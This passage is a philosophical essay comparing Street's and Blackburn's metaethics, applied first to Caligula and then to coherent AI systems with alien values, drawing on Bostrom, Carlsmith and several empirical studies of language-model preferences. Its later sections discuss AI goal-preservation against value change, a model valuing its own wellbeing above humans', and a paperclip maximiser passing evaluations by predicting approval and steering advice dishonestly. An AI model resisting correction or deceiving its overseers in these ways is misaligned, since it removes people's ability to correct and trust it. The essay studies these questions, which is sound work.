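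Constructivism doesn't determine how large *w* should be, or whether the magistrate should include it at all. A chess player can see that her opponent has most reason to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to let him. On Street's view, the magistrate's reasons follow from her own standpoint, so Caligula's reasons count in her decision only if she values people's acting on the reasons they have, or values something else that supports giving his reasons weight. Such values are first-order, and not everyone has them.

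The magistrate may also apply this value selectively. She might give a good deal of weight to the reasons of the ideally coherent anorexic, who harms mainly herself, and none to Caligula's. She might even make *w* negative for Caligula, because she finds it worse that a torturer should get what he wholeheartedly wants. Blackburn's theory doesn't settle the size of *w* either. The clerk thinks Caligula is mistaken, but he could still give weight to Caligula's frustration, since he may think it bad for anyone to have his plans ruined.

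How much someone cares about the harm, and about other people's freedom to pursue their own aims, would therefore usually be a better guide to whether she will try to stop an alien evaluator than what she thinks a reason is. The dispute between Street and Blackburn has more effect on what we can sincerely say to or about Caligula than on whether we stop him. It could still affect that decision when the stakes are low, or when we care a great deal about letting others act on their own reasons.

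The difference could also change whether we punish him once he is harmless. Suppose a stroke has paralysed Caligula, so that the magistrate no longer needs to lock him up to protect anybody, and punishing him wouldn't deter anyone else. Gardner suspects that we can't punish people without reproaching them, though he notes that Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard disagree. If Gardner is right, and if blame requires that the offender had a reason to act differently, the magistrate can't consistently punish Caligula while accepting Street's verdict. She would have to release him or adopt an account of blame more like Scanlon's, while her clerk could punish him on either account of blame.

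## What would each view say about a coherent AI with values unlike ours?

In writing on artificial intelligence, the counterpart to Caligula is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only basic goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would kill people if that led to more paperclips, even though harming them is not one of its basic goals. Engineers might one day build something like it by accident, so it is a more realistic case than Caligula.

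### Clever machines and strange goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence alone wouldn't prevent an AI from having values unlike ours. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, such as a machine with a strong desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for long.

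The thesis assumes very little about reasons. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He takes no stand on whether Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, is irrational, as long as we grant that the man could still be intelligent. Bostrom even allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. A superintelligent machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be superb at making paperclips.

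Street, Blackburn and a robust realist can therefore all accept the thesis. Street adds, as Bostrom does not, that the machine's reasons don't have to meet any standard beyond its own values. If it really has values, she has to say that it has reason to turn us into paperclips. Blackburn doubts that reasoning alone could reform even Hume's knave, so a murderous machine with faultless logic wouldn't surprise him. He can still condemn what it does and call its approval of killing false.

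Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* describes a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members can't say what makes a size correct. A great leader once declared a heap of 91 correct, and people took centuries to agree that it wasn't. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles, and 1957 is 103 × 19, which readers can work out but the pebble-sorters haven't noticed.

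Street can easily explain the sorters' mistake about 91. They overlooked that 91 is 7 × 13, just as her traveller overlooked that only a plane would get her to Rome in time. But a human visitor could know which heaps are correct without wanting to build any. A reader commenting on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* makes this point by asking whether someone who can see that 8 is incorrect will now devote his life to pebbles. It is natural to conclude that "correct" is just the sorters' word for "prime", and that they are asking a different question rather than making a mistake about morality.

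This works for their claims about heaps but not for everything they believe. The sorters also believe that the only justified reason to eat is to sort pebbles. A visitor who thinks hunger is a good enough reason disagrees with them about what to do, however we translate "correct". Street would say that the sorters may be right about their own reasons for eating, while Blackburn could say they are wrong.

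### Paperclips and helium

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Alienation and meta-ethics* asks whether you could have an overriding duty, such as maximising the amount of helium, that held no appeal for you however well you understood the world. Carlsmith calls a view externalist if it allows that you could fully understand such a duty and remain unmoved, and internalist if it doesn't. He compares what three views imply about Clippy, a paperclip maximiser. The last row below adds Blackburn, assuming he shares the clerk's opinion and thinks people's lives give Clippy a reason to spare them.

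| View | What should Clippy do? | What would Clippy want after ideal reflection? | Could we be wholly unmoved by what we should do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | Promote flourishing, or whatever the true values are | Paperclips | Yes |
| Internalist realism | The same | The same as it should do | No |
| Internalist anti-realism | Make paperclips | Paperclips | No |
| Blackburn, if he agrees with the clerk | Spare people | Paperclips | He couldn't sincerely judge this of himself |

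Street is close to the third view. Carlsmith thinks its main drawback is that we could no longer hope to show that Clippy is mistaken about its basic reasons. We could fight Clippy or trade with it, but it wouldn't care about the wrong things "in the eyes of the universe". A commenter on *Alienation and meta-ethics* observes that agreeing that Clippy should make paperclips feels very different from agreeing that it wants to. Street's verdict is controversial only because she means that Clippy should make them.

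Blackburn agrees with the externalist about Clippy but not about helium. If judging that I should make helium partly consists in being for making it, I can't make that judgement without feeling some pull towards helium. The externalist thinks I can, which leaves her with the worry that we might spend our lives on music and friendship when helium is what really matters.

Richard Chappell, who defends externalism, replies in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021) that she needn't worry. Normative truths don't vary across possible worlds, and unless we are sceptics, we already know that wellbeing matters in itself and helium doesn't. He thinks "people are what really matter" is a better objection to helium than "I would never care about it that much". He then argues that a metaethical theory should let us rule out helium, let us say that wrong-headed agents are wrong, and allow the moral truth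 to surprise even our idealised selves a little. For example, he gives some credence to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more for people who are worse off, although he is nearly certain he wouldn't accept it after ideal reflection.

Street passes the first test, since nothing in our standpoints supports devoting ourselves to helium, but she fails the second whenever the wrong-headed agent is coherent. She seems to fail the third too, because on her view something is a reason for me only if it follows from my standpoint, fully worked out. Blackburn passes the first two, and he can reject helium on the same moral grounds as Chappell. The third is harder for him. He can admit in general that there may be improvements he would never recognise, but it's less clear what attitude he would express by giving some credence to prioritarianism while feeling sure that no improvement he endorsed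 would lead him to it.

### Does a language model value anything?

Clippy values paperclips by stipulation, but we would have to find out whether a real system values anything. Street requires little sophistication for a practical standpoint, but she does require a commitment to taking the means to one's ends, which Joe lacked when he saw no reason to catch the last train home. Bostrom makes a similar point about machines, suggesting that an agent may only "have" motivations if they are connected with its decision processes.

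The best-known evidence concerns language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders, because some models always give the same letter when they have no clear preference.

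They then tried to fit one scale of value to each model's answers. Each outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) ).

For example, if *x* is worth 1 on average, *y* is worth 0, and their variances add up to 1, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. If no scale fits the answers well, the model's choices don't reflect a single ranking.

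The fit improved as models grew. A model's preferences form a cycle when it picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

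Newer models have shown the same coherence. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models in four areas, including animal species and public policies, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake.

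The judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged a model to try hard, the judges preferred that version 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could tell.

On Street's account, this counts against saying that the models value what they rank highly. If a system picks elephants over bees in a questionnaire but works no harder when elephants depend on its work, it looks like Joe, who won't catch his train. The result isn't decisive, though, because a conscientious translator might do her best work whichever charity received the fee. The models also did worse work for causes that their developers had probably trained them to avoid, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. That looks more like caring about an outcome than answering "A" on a questionnaire does.

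It can also be hard to tell whose values a ranking shows. An actor playing Caligula may express consistent preferences that aren't the actor's own. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, and its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Even a highly coherent ranking may therefore belong to a role the system has been assigned.

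A model's answers can shift even without an assigned role. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it wrote school essays, but never when it was asked directly.

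Street would need to know whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what a user wanted, and Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to determine this. If the preferences changed, there might be several small standpoints, or one with conflicts in it. If only the guesses changed, there might be a single standpoint that values giving people the kind of text they ask for.

Other tests show a closer connection between preferences and conduct. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that the estimates predicted later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. Zhou and Ackerman report a study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well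 the models performed.

The evidence so far is stronger for coherent rankings than for values in Street's sense. Her case for saying that a system has a standpoint would be stronger if the system pursued the same outcome through many different tasks, put effort into the means, and changed its plan on learning that the plan wouldn't work, and weaker if its priorities changed whenever the same question came up in a different kind of document. On her view, a system without a standpoint has no reasons. Blackburn couldn't call its moral judgements false, because it wouldn't be making any. Such a system might still be very dangerous, and we could switch it off without settling these questions.

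These models are not very alien either. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings resemble one another, and suggest this is because developers train them on much the same text. The models tend to rank saving lives above receiving money, and money above debt, as most people do.

### Which values should developers train in?

Before training, a system has no values for its developers to take into account. On Street's view, they must therefore decide how to train it from their own standpoints, and if they hate cruelty, they have reason to make it kind. Her view also implies that in choosing its values, they choose what reasons it will have. Suppose they carelessly produce a coherent paperclip maximiser. On both Street's and Blackburn's views, they should have trained it differently. But Street has to say that it has a reason to kill them, whereas Blackburn can say that it has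 reasons not to kill them and ignores those reasons.

Training can change a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They built the assembly from census data and had another model play six citizens, all Democrats or Republicans, for each question. Someone had to decide that these were the right people to imitate. Neither philosopher would think that matching the assembly makes a model's values good. Blackburn would want to know what the citizens approved of, because a model trained to match an assembly from a time when bear-baiting was popular might favor it.

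Developers might prefer to tell a system to be good and leave open what goodness ultimately is. This works for everyday purposes, because a realist, a constructivist and a quasi-realist can all tell the system not to help a poisoner. It works less well if the developers tell the system to follow the true morality even where humans would never endorse it. An externalist would take this as a serious instruction to look for truths that might not motivate us. Blackburn could read it as a warning that our outlook may need improving, but he would test any proposed improvement against other things we value. Street would ask whose standpoint the instruction refers to, because she thinks there are no moral truths apart from standpoints. If the developers don't say which reading they intend, the system may have to choose one itself.

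Instructing the AI to do whatever it has most reason to do would be even riskier. On Street's view, what it has most reason to do depends on what else it values, so if training had left it caring only about paperclips, it would comply by making paperclips.

### Would more reflection correct it?

The pebble-sorters plan to build an artificial intelligence, and they aren't worried about what it will do because they think anything clever enough to be dangerous will see that a heap of 8 is incorrect. A superintelligence would see that 8 isn't prime, but it would still build heaps of 8 if that were its goal.

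Of the views in the table, only internalist realism implies that Clippy would change its values if it understood enough. Even an internalist realist might not want to rely on this because, as Bostrom points out, a very intelligent machine could lack the faculty for grasping moral facts. Street and Blackburn both think that we test values by other values, so a system that values only paperclips will go on wanting them. Bostrom adds that it would usually have an instrumental reason to protect its goal from change, since a future self that cared about something else would make fewer paperclips. He allows some exceptions, such as an agent that already wants to become compassionate.

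Mazeika and colleagues found a hint of this in their models' rankings. When they added outcomes in which a model's own preferences would later be reversed, larger models tended to rank the severe reversals lower. They note that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

A system with mixed values is more likely to benefit from reflection. If it wants paperclips but also cares somewhat about people's pain, we can ask it to imagine the pain in detail or to explain why some people's pain should count and others' shouldn't. But reflection could also persuade it that its concern for people was a minor quirk that got in the way of making paperclips. On Street's view, the result depends on which value is more central to the system, and if it reasons without error, it will be right about its own reasons either way. Blackburn can say that a system whose reasoning leads it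 to give up pity has become worse, just as he can about Caligula. Both would have to see where the reflection led before deciding whether to welcome it. Developers who don't know which of a system's values are central should therefore be wary of relying on reflection to improve them.

### When should we take its word?

Chappell suggests deciding whether to trust an alien species' moral beliefs by looking at its particular judgements. If all we know is that the aliens evolved somewhere, we have no reason to expect them to be right about morality. But if we learn that they are generally sympathetic and want others to flourish, we can be fairly confident that their moral beliefs are broadly right, whatever process made them so. If they enjoy gratuitous torture, we should think them abhorrent.

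This test uses our own values, and Chappell admits it won't persuade anyone who doubts that they are reliable. That matters in Street's dispute with realists, but it matters less when deciding whether to follow a machine's advice. Street and Blackburn both use our own values to assess human values, so neither can object to our checking a machine the same way.

The check can still mislead us. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee gives a system 200 old cases in which everyone now agrees who should have received a transplant. The system gets them all right, then disagrees with the committee about a new case. If it got the old cases right because it cares about what the committee cares about, the committee should take its opinion seriously. But a system that cared only about paperclips could have got the same score by predicting what the committee would approve of. The committee should ask for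 the system's reasons and see whether they include something the members care about but had missed, such as a patient's dependent child. It should also test the system in the setting where doctors will use it, since Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's priorities in one kind of task may not carry over to another.

On Street's view, a system with horrible values could in principle help us learn what we have reason to do. The chair of the committee's reasons follow from her own standpoint and the facts, and a paperclip maximiser might be much better than she is at working them out. An accountant who despises her favourite charity can still tell her how much she can afford to give it. Blackburn could use the system in the same way, but he would say that it had told her what her values support, and that whether to act on them is a further question, which she can't answer without relying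 on some of her values. In practice, the chair would also need to know that the system was honest, and a paperclip maximiser would have a motive to steer her towards paperclips.

The more a recommendation conflicts with what we are confident about, the more likely the system is to have gone wrong. If a system with a good record recommended giving slightly more weight to the worst-off patients, the committee members might reasonably defer to it even if they didn't find its arguments fully convincing. But they should have the system checked for faults if it recommended spending the transplant budget on something with no medical use.
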